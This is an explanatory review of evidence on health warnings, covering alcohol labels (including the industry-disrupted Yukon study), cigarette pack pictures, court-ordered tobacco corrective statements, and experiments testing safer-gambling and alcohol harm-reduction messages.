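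Since November 1989, every container of alcohol sold in the United States has carried the same two-part warning. It says that women should not drink during pregnancy because of the risk of birth defects, and that alcohol impairs the ability to drive or operate machinery and may cause health problems. Vallance, Stockwell and colleagues (2020) point out in *Testing the Effectiveness of Enhanced Alcohol Warning Labels* that the law does not require colour, changing messages or a prominent position.

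In national surveys by Thomas Greenfield and colleagues, about a fifth of adults remembered seeing the alcohol warning label in 1990, and about half did by 1994. Unusually for a health message, the heaviest drinkers were the most likely to recall it, because it is printed on drink containers.

Vallance and colleagues report that the label affected behaviour mainly in particular situations. People who had seen it were more likely to avoid driving after drinking, to talk about drinking and pregnancy, and to stop someone else from driving drunk. Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption*, describe the evidence that it changed how much Americans drink as scant, although researchers have studied the label heavily. Consumption per head had been falling since the early 1980s, so a further fall after 1989 would not show that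 the label reduced drinking.

*The Impact of the Alcohol Warning Label on Drinking during Pregnancy* (Hankin, Firestone and colleagues, 1993) studied women at a prenatal clinic in inner-city Detroit. After alcohol labels began to warn about pregnancy, lighter drinkers cut down by a small but statistically significant amount. Heavier drinkers, whose babies were at the greatest risk, did not change their drinking significantly. Average drinking among pregnant women could therefore have fallen with little effect on the number of children harmed.

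Tim Stockwell, an alcohol researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, blames the labels' design. He told Plonka (2020), in *Study was halted over YG's fear of litigation*, that people briefly notice the small black-and-white labels, "and then they merge into the background". This is plausible, but the American experience can't confirm it because every container carried the same design.

### Words and pictures on cigarette packs

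Cigarette packs allow a better test because countries have used very different warnings. The United States had a single text from 1966 and four rotating texts from 1985. Canada added colour pictures of diseased organs and other harms in 2001. Many countries followed, but tobacco companies' lawsuits delayed pictures on American packs for years. According to the international research summarised in *Testing Alcohol Labels as a Tool to Communicate Cancer Risk to Drinkers* (Hobin, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2020), large front-of-pack warnings with colour pictures and specific, changing messages influence smokers by catching their attention, provoking an unpleasant reaction and keeping the message in mind.

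Noar and colleagues' 2015 review pooled 37 experiments that compared picture warnings with text warnings. Pictures did better on 20 of 23 outcomes, including attention, emotional reactions and intention to quit, but few of the experiments measured smoking itself.

Studies of Canada's introduction of picture warnings have produced conflicting results. *Global Health Warnings on Tobacco Packaging* (Gospodinov and Irvine, 2004) compared surveys from just before and just after the change and found no discernible effect on the share of Canadians who smoked. *The Effect of Graphic Cigarette Warning Labels on Smoking Behavior* (Azagba and Sharaf, 2013) used data from 1998 to 2008 and estimated lower odds of smoking (odds ratio 0.88) and higher odds of trying to quit (1.33). The longer period allows time for a slow effect to appear, but also for other policies to affect smoking. Because the change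 was nationwide, there was no province without the new warnings to use as a comparison.

Randomised trials avoid that problem. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of 2,149 adult smokers in North Carolina and California. The smokers brought in their cigarettes every week for four weeks, and staff stuck warnings on the packs. Half got pictures on the front and back, and half got text on the side. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit during the trial, compared with 34% in the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week.

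The difference of 1.9 percentage points means that about one extra person was not smoking for every 53 who received the pictures. That would be worthwhile for something so cheap, if it lasted. But many people who stop for a week start again, and the trial ended after a month. Strong and colleagues repackaged cigarettes for 357 smokers in San Diego (*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions and Smoking Behavior After 3 Months*, 2021). Those who received packs with pictures had a lower opinion of cigarettes and thought more about quitting, but did not smoke less. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Brewer's team found.

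### The Yukon labels and the industry's objections

Yukon and the Northwest Territories are the only parts of Canada that require warnings on alcohol. Since 1991 their liquor stores have put small labels about pregnancy on containers, and the Northwest Territories labels also mention driving and general health. In 2017 Erin Hobin, of Public Health Ontario, and Stockwell persuaded Yukon's government-owned liquor corporation to test labels closer to modern cigarette warnings in Whitehorse, the capital, which has about 28,000 people.

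The new labels were larger than the old one, bright yellow with a red border, and came in three versions. One warned that alcohol can cause cancer, including breast and colon cancer. Another gave Canada's low-risk drinking guidelines, which at the time allowed up to 10 standard drinks a week for women and 15 for men. The third showed how many standard drinks the container held. The plan was to rotate them for eight months in the city's one government liquor store, alongside posters and radio advertisements.

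Staff began applying the cancer and guideline labels on 20 November 2017. They stopped on 19 December, after national alcohol trade associations complained to the government. According to Vallance and colleagues, the stated objections were that the territory had no legal authority to label the containers and that the labels infringed trademarks and defamed the products. A letter sent on behalf of a craft brewers' association in British Columbia made similar complaints to Stockwell's university, according to the *Northern Territories Alcohol Labels Study* project page of CISUR, his research institute there.

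John Streicker, the minister responsible for the liquor corporation, worried about years of litigation that the territory couldn't afford. According to the researchers' own legal analysis, summarised in the University of Victoria's *Alcohol Industry Interference With Warning Label Research*, the government had every right to apply the labels. No court decided the question, because the government gave way first. In February 2018 it let the study continue on condition that the cancer label did not return. The guideline labels went back on in April and the standard-drink labels in May, and labelling ended at the end of July. The government never ran the posters and radio advertisements.

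The companies had not paid for the labels and had no formal say over them, but the threat of a lawsuit was enough to remove the one that named a disease. (Ireland passed a law in 2018 requiring cancer warnings on alcohol, but has since postponed them.) The objections also publicized the labels. The University of Victoria's summary estimates that millions of people saw them in news coverage, and 68% of the articles about the study supported cancer warnings on alcohol.

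### What the Yukon sales figures can show

Zhao and colleagues ran an interrupted time series analysis of monthly sales data supplied by the liquor corporation. The data ran from July 2015 to December 2018, covering 28 months before the labels and 14 months from their introduction. They converted the sales into standard drinks (17.05 millilitres of pure alcohol) per resident aged 15 and over. Five smaller Yukon towns and the Northwest Territories, which kept their old labels, served as controls. The model adjusted for season, underlying trend, income and population make-up.

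About 300,000 labels went on 98% of the containers sold in the Whitehorse store. During the labelling period, total sales per person were 6.31% lower than the model predicted they would have been without the labels. Sales of labelled products fell by 6.59%, and sales of unlabelled products, such as very small bottles and single cans of beer, rose by 6.91%. In the rural Yukon stores, total sales rose by a statistically insignificant 2.8%. Stockwell told Plonka that he had thought the labels would inform people but hadn't expected them to change what people bought.

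Zhao and colleagues see the rise in sales of unlabelled products as a sign that the labels caused the fall in sales of labelled ones, since some customers may have switched to avoid the warnings. Sales of labelled products fell from 44.5 to 41.5 drinks a month per person, while sales of unlabelled products rose from 0.82 to 0.88, so the rise offset only about 2% of the fall. Unlabelled sales had also been growing every year since 2015 across all the areas. The model allows for a general trend, but a rise in a category that was already growing is weak evidence that people were avoiding labels.

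The timing is the hardest part to explain. Zhao and colleagues ran a second model that split the period into phases:

| Period | Labels staff were applying | Change in total sales |
|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2017 | Cancer (about 47,000) and guidelines (about 53,000) | −2.3% |
| Jan–Mar 2018 | None | −4.2% |
| Apr–Jul 2018 | Guidelines (about 117,000) and standard drinks (about 92,000) | −11.4% |
| Aug–Dec 2018 | The old pregnancy warning | −11.9% |

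(The article's own discussion gives the first three figures as about 3%, 5% and 7%, without explaining the difference. The first model, which treated the labelling period as a whole, put the fall after July at 10%.)

The cancer label can't explain most of this fall. It made up about 15% of the labels and went on containers for one month, during the phase with the smallest fall. Some labelled bottles stayed on the shelves into the new year, and the dispute over the label kept it in the news, so it may have contributed to the later falls. But the study can't separate its effect from that of the other labels or the publicity, and the industry's intervention prevented a proper test.

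If sales depended on the labels customers could see, they should have recovered at least partly when the labels stopped. Instead, they stayed as low as before or fell further. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effect built up over time, and that the return of the old label may have prompted new discussion. Either is possible, but a recovery would also have been counted in the labels' favour, so there was little chance that the data would count against them. Lopez Bernal and colleagues had this problem in mind when they advised researchers to decide in advance what shape of change to expect.

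Alternatively, something else may have changed in Whitehorse during 2018. Canada legalised cannabis that October and a government store opened in the city, though Zhao and colleagues found no difference in alcohol sales before and after that date. They could not adjust for the number of tourists, who buy alcohol but do not count as residents. Drinkers may also have bought their alcohol elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues put liquor stores' share of recorded alcohol sales at 65%, and *Examining the Impact of Alcohol Labels on Awareness and Knowledge* puts the government-run stores' share at about 50%. Bars and private outlets sold the rest, so customers who switched to them would appear to be drinking less.

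The controls make it unlikely that a trend across northern Canada caused the fall. But because only Whitehorse had the labels, the effect of a local change there in 2018 would be hard to tell apart from the labels' effect, however small the *p*-values.

Hobin and colleagues surveyed 2,049 drinkers outside liquor stores in Whitehorse and in Yellowknife, the capital of the Northwest Territories, before the labels were introduced and at two later points. Drinkers in Whitehorse had clearly noticed the cancer labels. Two months after the labels stopped, the share of people who mentioned a cancer warning without prompting had risen by 24.2 percentage points there and by 0.6 points in Yellowknife.

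The share of people who knew that alcohol can cause cancer rose by 12.1 percentage points in Whitehorse, but also by 11.6 points in Yellowknife, which had no cancer labels. The odds ratio for the difference was 1.1, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 1.5, so the data do not support Hobin and colleagues' conclusion that the labels increased knowledge. News coverage prompted by the industry's complaint may have taught people in both cities. However, only about 9% of the people approached took part, and around half of them dropped out between surveys.

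### Court-ordered statements by cigarette makers

In 1999 the US Justice Department sued cigarette companies under a law against racketeering. Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006 that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public, and ordered them to issue corrective statements about addiction, disease, second-hand smoke, "light" cigarettes and the manipulation of nicotine.

The racketeering law limited what she could order. Judge Tatel (2015), in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, explains that it allows courts only to "prevent and restrain" future violations, not to punish past ones or undo their effects. On that ground the appeals court had already stopped the government from claiming $280 billion of the companies' proceeds. The same limit ruled out a national programme to help smokers quit and a counter-marketing campaign, the kind of advertising that "truth" used.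 The court allowed the corrective statements, on the narrow reasoning that a company forced to tell the truth would find it harder to go on lying.

The companies then fought over the wording for years. Each statement in the text that Kessler approved in 2012 began with a federal court's ruling that the companies "deliberately deceived the American public", followed by "Here is the truth". In 2015 the appeals court removed the sentence about deceit because it dealt with past conduct. The companies also objected to admitting that they had "intentionally designed cigarettes" to be addictive, but the court kept that wording because they had not challenged it in an earlier appeal. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, another ruling in April 2017 removed "Here is the truth".

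The final statements kept the facts about smoking, including that it kills 1,200 Americans a day, but lost most of the explanation of why the companies were publishing them. Before the wording was final, a 2011 study compared versions proposed by the government, the companies, the health groups in the case and the study's own researchers. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that the study found the statements highly effective at correcting misconceptions. This shows that the statements can work on people who read them in a study, but not how much the later cuts reduced their effect.

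The first statements appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, eleven years after the order. They reached company websites in June 2018 and cigarette packs that November. Signs in shops took longest because retailers objected too. The Justice Department's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements* (2022) describes the agreement that ended the dispute. The agreement covered about 200,000 of the country's 300,000 cigarette retailers. The signs went up by October 2023 and stayed until June 2025.

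In early 2018, some months into the television and newspaper campaign, 40.6% of American adults and 50.5% of smokers said they had seen the statements. Among adults with no education beyond high school, who are more likely to smoke, only 34.5% remembered them. "Tips from Former Smokers", a government campaign that showed people living with smoking-related disease, had reached almost 80% of smokers in three months.

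A second survey, in 2019, also covered websites and packs. Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements*, found that 45.8% of adults and 66.8% of smokers had seen at least one statement in the past year. Smokers who had seen more than one kind had higher odds of seriously considering quitting within six months than smokers who had seen none (odds ratio 2.19, interval 1.10 to 4.34). They were not significantly more likely to have tried to quit in the past year (1.31, interval 0.69 to 2.52).

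Both results come from one questionnaire answered by 610 smokers. Smokers who already wanted to quit may have been more likely to remember the statements, which could produce the link with intentions even if the statements had no effect. Some of the reported attempts to quit may also have come before the person saw any statement. The survey therefore doesn't establish whether the statements changed smoking, and its confidence intervals are wide enough that it could have missed a modest effect.

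The shop signs reached fewer people, though they stood where smokers buy cigarettes. *Self-reported exposure and reactions to cigarette corrective statements at the point-of-sale* (2026) describes a late-2024 survey in which 26.2% of adult smokers and 18.4% of people aged 15 to 20 said they had seen one in the past year. In the same shops, 84.0% of the smokers and 74.3% of the young people had noticed tobacco advertising. Most people who saw the signs trusted them, and 71.4% of the smokers who saw them said the signs had made them think about the risks.

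Some shops did not put the signs up properly. *Inequities in the compliance of court-ordered ... corrective statements* (2026) analysed 33,977 inspections by an auditor that the companies hired and the court approved, and found that shops complied in 80.4% of them. The odds of a serious breach were 2.2 times as high in the neighbourhoods with the largest share of Black residents as in those with the smallest. Researchers visited 627 shops in New York City and New Jersey for *Examining the implementation of court-ordered cigarette corrective statements* (2026) and found signs in 92.2% of them. Shops in the areas with the most Black residents were also less likely to display signs (88.6%) than shops in the areas with the fewest (96.4%).

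## Experiments that tested gambling messages on gamblers

Gambling is easier to study by experiment than smoking or drinking. Researchers can give people money to bet, randomly assign who sees a message and record every stake within a few minutes. Unlike the Yukon results, the results of these experiments don't depend on what people remember or on what else was changing in a town at the time.

A group of psychologists led by Philip Newall of the University of Bristol ran most of these experiments. Newall sat on an advisory board of the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, until 2025, and has worked on projects funded by Clean Up Gambling, which campaigns for stricter rules. His team usually published its planned analyses before collecting data, which leaves less room for these ties to influence the results.

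### Betting money that people could keep

The team recruited adults in Britain who had gambled online through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In a typical experiment, participants first earned a bonus through a small task, such as copying distorted letters, so that the money would feel more like their own. They could then keep the bonus or bet any part of it, and the researchers paid out whatever was left at the end, including winnings. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the message while they decided, and the rest played the same game without it.

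The main measure in most of the experiments is the amount a person bet divided by the amount they could have bet, including winnings they could stake again. Suppose Ann and Ben each start with £5. Ann never bets. Ben stakes £10 over several spins, gets £10 back and stops. Both leave with £5, but Ann bet 0% of what she could have, while Ben bet £10 of a possible £15, or 67%. Comparing final balances would miss this difference, and balances also depend heavily on luck.

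### "When the fun stops, stop"

"When the fun stops, stop" was the main slogan of British gambling companies from 2014 to 2021, and they put it in betting-shop windows, on websites and in television advertisements. An industry-funded body, the Senet Group, ran the campaign for most of that time, according to van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues (*When the Fun Stops, Stop*, 2021). Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues tested the slogan in three experiments between May 2019 and October 2020 (*Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" gambling message*, 2022).

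| Experiment | Participants | People who saw the message, compared with people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Nine bets of 10p each on the FA Cup final, a major English football match | 506 | Accepted 41.3% of the bets, against 37.8% (odds ratio 1.22, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.61) |
| Online roulette with a £3 bonus | 1,500 | Yellow version: bet 3.64% more of their available money (0.00% to 7.27%). Black-and-white version: no credible difference |
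| Football betting website with a £3 bonus | 1,003 | No credible difference. The largest was a 5.87% higher probability of betting everything (−1.44% to 13.20%) |

The intervals for roulette and the football website are Bayesian credibility intervals. Given the data and the statistical model, each has a 95% probability of containing the true effect.

*No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling*, a set of slides by the researchers, lists three industry complaints about the FA Cup experiment. The on-screen message lacked the usual GambleAware and over-18 logos, the stakes were too small, and the participants were not betting their own money. For the later experiments, the researchers copied the current message from the industry's website and raised the stakes. The third complaint still stands, and it applies to every experiment of this kind.

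No experiment found that the slogan reduced betting. The FA Cup result also makes a useful reduction unlikely. At the bottom of the interval, an odds ratio of 0.93, the message would have cut the share of bets accepted from 37.8% to about 36%. At the top, it would have raised the share to about 49%.

The evidence of backfire is much weaker. The researchers report that the strongest effect in each of the three experiments pointed towards more betting, which is some evidence of backfire. But each experiment on roulette or the football website had several outcomes, so the strongest one was likely to look notable by chance. Only the yellow message in the roulette game produced a credible increase, and its interval starts at zero. A black-and-white version with the same words had no credible effect. The slogan probably did not reduce betting while people were looking at it, and it may or may not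 have increased betting slightly.

### "Take time to think"

In October 2021 most of the British gambling industry switched to the slogan "Take time to think". Newall, Hayes and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the "take time to think" safer gambling message*, tested it on 2,278 online gamblers in spring 2022. Participants had a £5 bonus, roughly what a typical British online casino player stakes, and could bet between 10p and £2 on each spin of a roulette wheel. One group saw no message, another saw the slogan on the screen throughout, and a third saw the slogan and also got a pop-up that covered the game until they closed it. The pop-up was more prominent than the slogan usually is on gambling websites.

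The experiment found no differences between the groups large enough to rule out chance. Both groups that saw the slogan bet about two percentage points less of their available money than the group that did not. People who got the pop-up took about half a second longer between spins, against an average of 9.7 seconds. People who saw the slogan without the pop-up made 7.6 spins on average, compared with 8.3 for people who saw no message. In every group, fewer than 3% asked for a link to GamCare, the main British support service.

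The two-point fall in betting could still be real, because the researchers estimated that the smallest difference they could reliably detect was about five or six points. On a £5 stake, two points is 10p. A message costs so little to display that even 10p per player might be worthwhile, but nobody yet knows whether the effect exists.

Two findings suggest that a short game with a free £5 is not too artificial for anything to change how people play it. Participants who scored higher on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire, bet more of their money, as would be expected outside the experiment. And in an earlier experiment with a similar game, the team made players wait at least 60 seconds between spins, which cut the share of money bet by about 4.6 percentage points and the number of spins by 1.6 among people who gambled. The forced delay therefore worked in the same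 sort of game in which a slogan asking people to take their time had no measurable effect.

The team also ran six checks on whether the slogan affected people with gambling problems differently. One suggested that people with higher problem-gambling scores bet more after the pop-up. The researchers did not think this was strong evidence, and one chance result in six checks is not surprising.

### Telling gamblers what a game costs

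Neither slogan gives any facts about gambling, unlike a label that states how much players lose on a game. The wording of such a label affects how many people understand it.

British rules let online casino games state the odds as a "return to player" or as a "house edge". If someone makes 100 bets of £1 on a game with a 90% return to player, the game pays back £90 on average and the player loses £10. The house edge is the share of the money bet that the player loses on average, here 10%. "This game has an average percentage payout of 90%" and "This game keeps 10% of all money bet on average" therefore describe the same game.

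Both percentages apply to every pound bet, including winnings bet again. A player who starts with £100 and keeps betting all of it will have £90 on average after one round, £81 after two and about £35 after ten. A player who reads "90%" as the share of their money they will take home is therefore badly mistaken.

Newall, Walasek and Ludvig, in *Equivalent gambling warning labels are perceived differently*, showed 407 online gamblers either a house-edge label or a return-to-player label and asked them to choose its meaning from four answers. Of those who saw the house-edge label, 66.5% chose correctly, compared with 45.6% of those who saw the return-to-player label. Guessing would get 25%. The return-to-player label led many people to think that the game gave out a prize nine times in ten. In a separate experiment with 399 gamblers, people who saw the house-edge label rated their chances of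 coming out ahead as lower.

Rewording one sentence greatly improved understanding, but neither experiment measured betting. When the researchers ran the study in 2019, British companies appeared to use only the less clear return-to-player version, although the rules allowed both. *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels* (Newall, Walasek and colleagues, 2022) later found that companies mostly put the labels in small type on obscure help screens, so clearer wording would do little for players who never open those screens.

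### Messages written outside the industry

Since 2023 Australia has required gambling advertisements to carry one of seven taglines, which the companies did not write. Three warn people that they will probably lose, such as "Chances are you're about to lose". Three are meant to make gamblers consider their own behaviour, such as "Think. Is this a bet you really want to place?" One is about what else the money could buy. Hall & Partners' *Gambling Tagline Report* (2022) describes the interviews and online survey that the government commissioned to test the taglines. The final choice of seven from ten relied on people's ratings. Sports bettors in Britain and the United States later rated the seven higher than "Take time to think" and "Gamble responsibly" on most questions, including whether the message suggested cutting back.

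Britain also plans to replace the industry's slogans with independent ones. Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *99% of Gamblers Lose in the Long Run*, tried to find better wording for messages that warn people they are likely to lose. They asked 4,025 British gamblers how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that each of ten such messages made them want to gamble less, was relevant to them, was relevant to people harmed by gambling, and challenged them to try to win. The researchers ranked the messages on each question, with a stronger challenge ranking lower, and averaged the four ranks.

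| Message | Average place | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of gamblers lose in the long run | 2.5 | Earlier research, slightly reworded |
| Whether you win or lose, the gambling companies are always the real winners | 3.25 | Earlier research, slightly reworded |
| Odds are: you lose | 4 | New |
| Gambling comes at a cost | 4 | Proposed by GambleAware |
| Gambling adverts show people winning, but most gamblers lose overall | 4.5 | New |
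| Chances are you're about to lose | 5.75 | In use in Australia |
| You win some. You lose more | 6.75 | In use in Australia |
| What are you prepared to lose today? Set a deposit limit | 7.25 | In use in Australia |
| What does gambling cost you? Stop in time | 7.25 | In use in Belgium |
| Odds are: they win | 9.75 | In use in Greater Manchester, England |

The five messages already in use ranked lowest, but none was a slogan of the British gambling industry. Three were Australia's taglines, and a local authority used the one in last place. The ranking is therefore evidence that independent messages vary in quality, not that they are better than the industry's.

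Changing "they win" to "you lose" moved a message from last to joint third. It is presumably obvious to regular gamblers, and less so to others, that they lose when the company wins. As in the house-edge result, the new message gave the same information in a clearer sentence.

The differences between the messages were modest. On wanting to gamble less, the top message scored 5.2 and the bottom one 4.3, so even the best wording got people only to "somewhat agree". Only one of the ten messages scored above the midpoint on relevance to the participant. People with more severe gambling problems found the messages more relevant, but they also felt more challenged to win. The last-placed message was the only one already in use in Britain, so some participants may have been tired of it.

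The winning message also has an accuracy problem. A gambling executive told a parliamentary committee that 99% of the customers on his company's sites would lose, and the message extends that figure to all gamblers.

Ratings can mislead, as they did with "Think. Don't Smoke", although Newall and colleagues cite tobacco research suggesting that messages people rate as effective tend to work better. A regulator can't tell even from accurate ratings how much less people will bet.

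Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Emotional Harm Prevention (Safer) Gambling Messages*, repeated the exercise with messages about the benefits of not gambling. They had 4,204 British gamblers rate ten messages, and the two rated highest were new ones about relationships and happiness. In written comments, some participants said the messages were judgmental or seemed meant to cause guilt. The article also describes an earlier eight-week trial in which nine messages of this positive type had no significant effect on how much people said they spent. Self-reported spending is unreliable, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

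### Records of real betting

Betting companies record every bet, and their records would be the best evidence on how Australia's taglines affect gambling. But Australia introduced the taglines nationwide, as Canada did with its picture warnings, so neither country had a comparison group. The recent Australian research on betting records is about other measures.

Australian betting companies must also send customers regular statements of their gambling. Gainsbury, Chandrakumar and Heirene, in *Use and impact of government-mandated activity statements for online gambling in Australia*, found no significant change in how often customers bet or how much they deposited around the time the statements went out. Many customers said the statements were useful.

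*Study: Win Or Lose, Sports Bettors Keep Coming Back For More* (Edelstein, 2026) reports on another Australian team's analysis of a year of bets by nearly 25,000 customers of two online companies. Only about 13% of customers used any of the tools for controlling their gambling. Deposit limits seemed to have little effect on whether people came back to bet after a win or a loss, while self-exclusion and time-management tools had more. Notices telling people they had passed a limit they had set led to less frequent betting, but those who kept betting after a notice chose riskier bets, with average odds about 42% higher. Customers chose whether to use these tools, so people who set limits may differ from those who don't.

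An older study, *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, compares two wordings of a message on a real gambling site, across 1.6 million sessions by about 70,000 players. The site first used a simple pop-up, then a fuller one that compared players with others and corrected mistaken beliefs about gambling. Among heavily involved gamblers, 0.67% stopped playing at once after the simple message and 1.39% after the fuller one. The rate doubled, but that is only about one extra person stopping for every 140 who saw the message. The two periods had different players, so part of the difference may have another cause.

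### An operator's message against newly written ones

*GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of industry and independent messages. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research consultancy, ran the experiment in August 2025 with 4,532 British adults who gambled. The work was funded by settlements that gambling companies had paid to the regulator.

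Participants looked at an imitation gambling website and chose how much of an imaginary £100 to stake on a game. They were randomly assigned to see either no message or one of three. One message, taken from a real operator's website with small changes, gave clear information about tools for controlling gambling. BIT wrote the other two. Both compared these tools to the safety equipment on a rollercoaster, to suggest that everyone should use them, and one also asked people to reflect on their own gambling.

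Afterwards, participants said how likely they were to take each of six protective steps in the next three months, such as setting a deposit limit or contacting a helpline. Averaged across the six steps, the share who called a step moderately or very likely was 21.1% without a message and 24.5% with BIT's basic message. These averages are not the share of people who planned to take at least one step. For setting a deposit limit, the share was 37.2% without a message and 42.0% with the basic message. BIT treats these intentions as an upper limit on what people would actually do.

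The operator's message did almost as well. Its average across the six steps was about 23.5%, although one of BIT's charts gives 24.5%. BIT's two messages combined were not significantly better. The difference between the operator's message and no message also narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06), so the data are consistent with BIT's messages having either a small advantage or none.

About 8% of participants who saw no message closed the website without choosing a game, compared with 14% to 17% of those who saw one of the three messages. The operator's message was no worse than BIT's two on this measure. Among people who chose a game, no message significantly changed the amount staked. Participants found the operator's message easier to understand and more supportive, but fewer remembered seeing it (41.5%, against 49.4% and 54.5% for BIT's).

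The trial does not show that industry messages are generally as good as independent ones, because BIT chose this message for its clarity and says most industry messages are not like it. An earlier audit found mostly short slogans, some of which promoted gambling or made the individual solely responsible. The trial better supports the conclusion that a message's content matters more than who wrote it. An operator can write a useful message, and the slogans are probably weak because they contain nothing a person could use. Control still matters, because whoever controls a message decides whether the public gets the clear version or the slogan.

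BIT's messages had the most effect on the people who needed them least, the 59% of participants with no sign of gambling problems. With the basic message, their average intention rose from 13.4% to 20.6%, while everyone else's went from 32.7% to 32.4%. People who had signed up to a self-exclusion register could not take part, so the trial left out many of those whom gambling had harmed most.

In *Not always as advertised*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues showed each of 2,741 British gamblers one randomly assigned 30-second television advertisement and measured their urge to gamble before and after, on a scale from 0 to 36. The advertisements included gambling companies' own safer-gambling spots and two campaigns by GambleAware, a charity that was funded by industry donations. One GambleAware campaign, "Bet regret", was a comic one with wrestlers, and the other tried to reduce stigma by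 having people describe how gambling had harmed them.

| Advertisement | Average urge among people who felt any, before and after | Share who felt no urge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture, coffee or wood preservative | 7.0 → 5.8 | 10.6% → 34.9% |
| Gambling company offering a free bet or similar | 7.3 → 9.4 | 5.6% → 5.3% |
| Gambling company on safer gambling | 7.2 → 7.2 | 11.1% → 21.6% |
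| GambleAware, "bet regret" | 7.2 → 5.5 | 9.1% → 32.2% |
| GambleAware, stigma | 6.7 → 4.6 | 18.1% → 71.8% |

Urges to gamble fell even after an advertisement for furniture, perhaps because answering questions about gambling makes people think about it. They fell less after the gambling companies' safer-gambling advertisements, likely in part because these use the same logos and colours as the companies' ordinary advertising. "Bet regret" reduced urges no more than the furniture advertisement did, while the stigma campaign reduced them much more.

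The same charity, with the same donors, made both the campaign that worked and the one that didn't, so funding can't explain the difference. People who had been harmed by gambling helped design the stigma campaign, and Newall and colleagues think their involvement may matter more than keeping the industry out. This is a guess based on two campaigns that also differed in tone and subject, with three advertisements from each.

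### One session and one viewing

All the experiments on betting were short. The "Take time to think" study took participants less than nine minutes on average, and the median time in BIT's trial was four minutes. Gambling harm usually builds up through repeated losses over months, and nobody in these studies could lose money they needed to live on. People may also bet a bonus more freely than their own money. The Australian betting records show something similar, with stakes 41% higher on the day after a win. The amounts bet in the experiments are therefore a poor guide to ordinary gambling, but comparing people who saw a message with people who did not can still be fair.

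Participants' earlier exposure to the message is harder to allow for. British gamblers had lived with "When the fun stops, stop" for about five years by the time of the first experiment, so the control group had seen the slogan too, just not that day. The experiments measure the effect of one more viewing and can't show whether the campaign had already had an effect, good or bad. Repetition could also make people stop noticing a message that worked at first. Outside the laboratory, safer-gambling messages also compete with the industry's ordinary advertising, on which companies spend more than £1.5 billion a year in Britain, according to a University of Bristol report.

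No experiment has tested whether years of such messages change what people think is normal, or whom they blame for the harm. Critics of "gamble responsibly" say it teaches the public to blame gamblers. BIT asked participants about this, and about 55% agreed that people who experience gambling harm are responsible for their situation, whichever message they had seen. Seeing one message once was unlikely to change that figure, but a slogan repeated for a decade might. All these studies tested adults who already gambled, so the results don't show how the messages affect children, who see the same advertisements during football matches.

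## Experiments and reviews of alcohol messages

The Behavioural Insights Team's gambling trial compared one operator's message with two new ones. In Australia, Brennan, Schoenaker and colleagues (2020) made a much broader comparison for alcohol in *Comparing responses to public health and industry-funded alcohol harm reduction advertisements*. They gathered all the suitable English-language video advertisements they could find from 2006 to 2014 that urged adults to drink less or more safely. Governments and non-profit organisations made 83 of them, and social aspects organisations, which alcohol companies set up together, made 28.

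In late 2015 the team recruited 2,923 Australians who drank at least once a week, about half of them at levels that national guidelines class as high risk. They randomly assigned 2,174 people to the public health advertisements and 749 to the industry ones. The groups were unequal because the researchers wanted about 70 viewers for every advertisement. Each person watched three advertisements from the assigned set, twice each, and answered questions about motivation after each one. At the end, participants answered questions about drinking in the coming week and about what drinkers are like.

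| Answer | Public health advertisements | Industry advertisements | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt motivated to drink less (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 3.06 | −0.09 (−0.17 to −0.01) |
| Felt motivated to behave responsibly or not get drunk (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.43 | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.06) |
| Felt motivated to drink less around minors and never supply them (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.38 | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.02) |
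| Sees drinkers as fun, popular, exciting and confident (1 to 7) | 4.29 | 4.38 | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.18) |
| Sees drinkers as successful, attractive, healthy and so on (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 3.97 | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) |
| Intends to avoid alcohol next week | 25.5% | 20.8% | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.63 to 0.94) |
| Intends to drink on fewer occasions | 50.7% | 48.4% | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.08) |
| Intends to drink less on each occasion | 52.4% | 47.5% | Odds ratio 0.82 (0.69 to 0.97) |

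All eight differences favour the public health advertisements, though two are close to zero. Four are statistically significant, but none would remain so after the simplest correction for testing eight outcomes, which requires a *p*-value below about 0.006; the smallest was 0.011. Because all eight point the same way, chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern than for any one row, although the answers overlap too much to count as eight separate pieces of evidence.

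The effects are small. On motivation to drink less, the groups differed by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. On the two intentions with a significant difference, the gap was about five percentage points. Brennan and colleagues argue that a national campaign could make these small differences large by reaching many people many times. It could, but repetition may also make a message less effective, and nobody in the experiment saw an advertisement more than twice.

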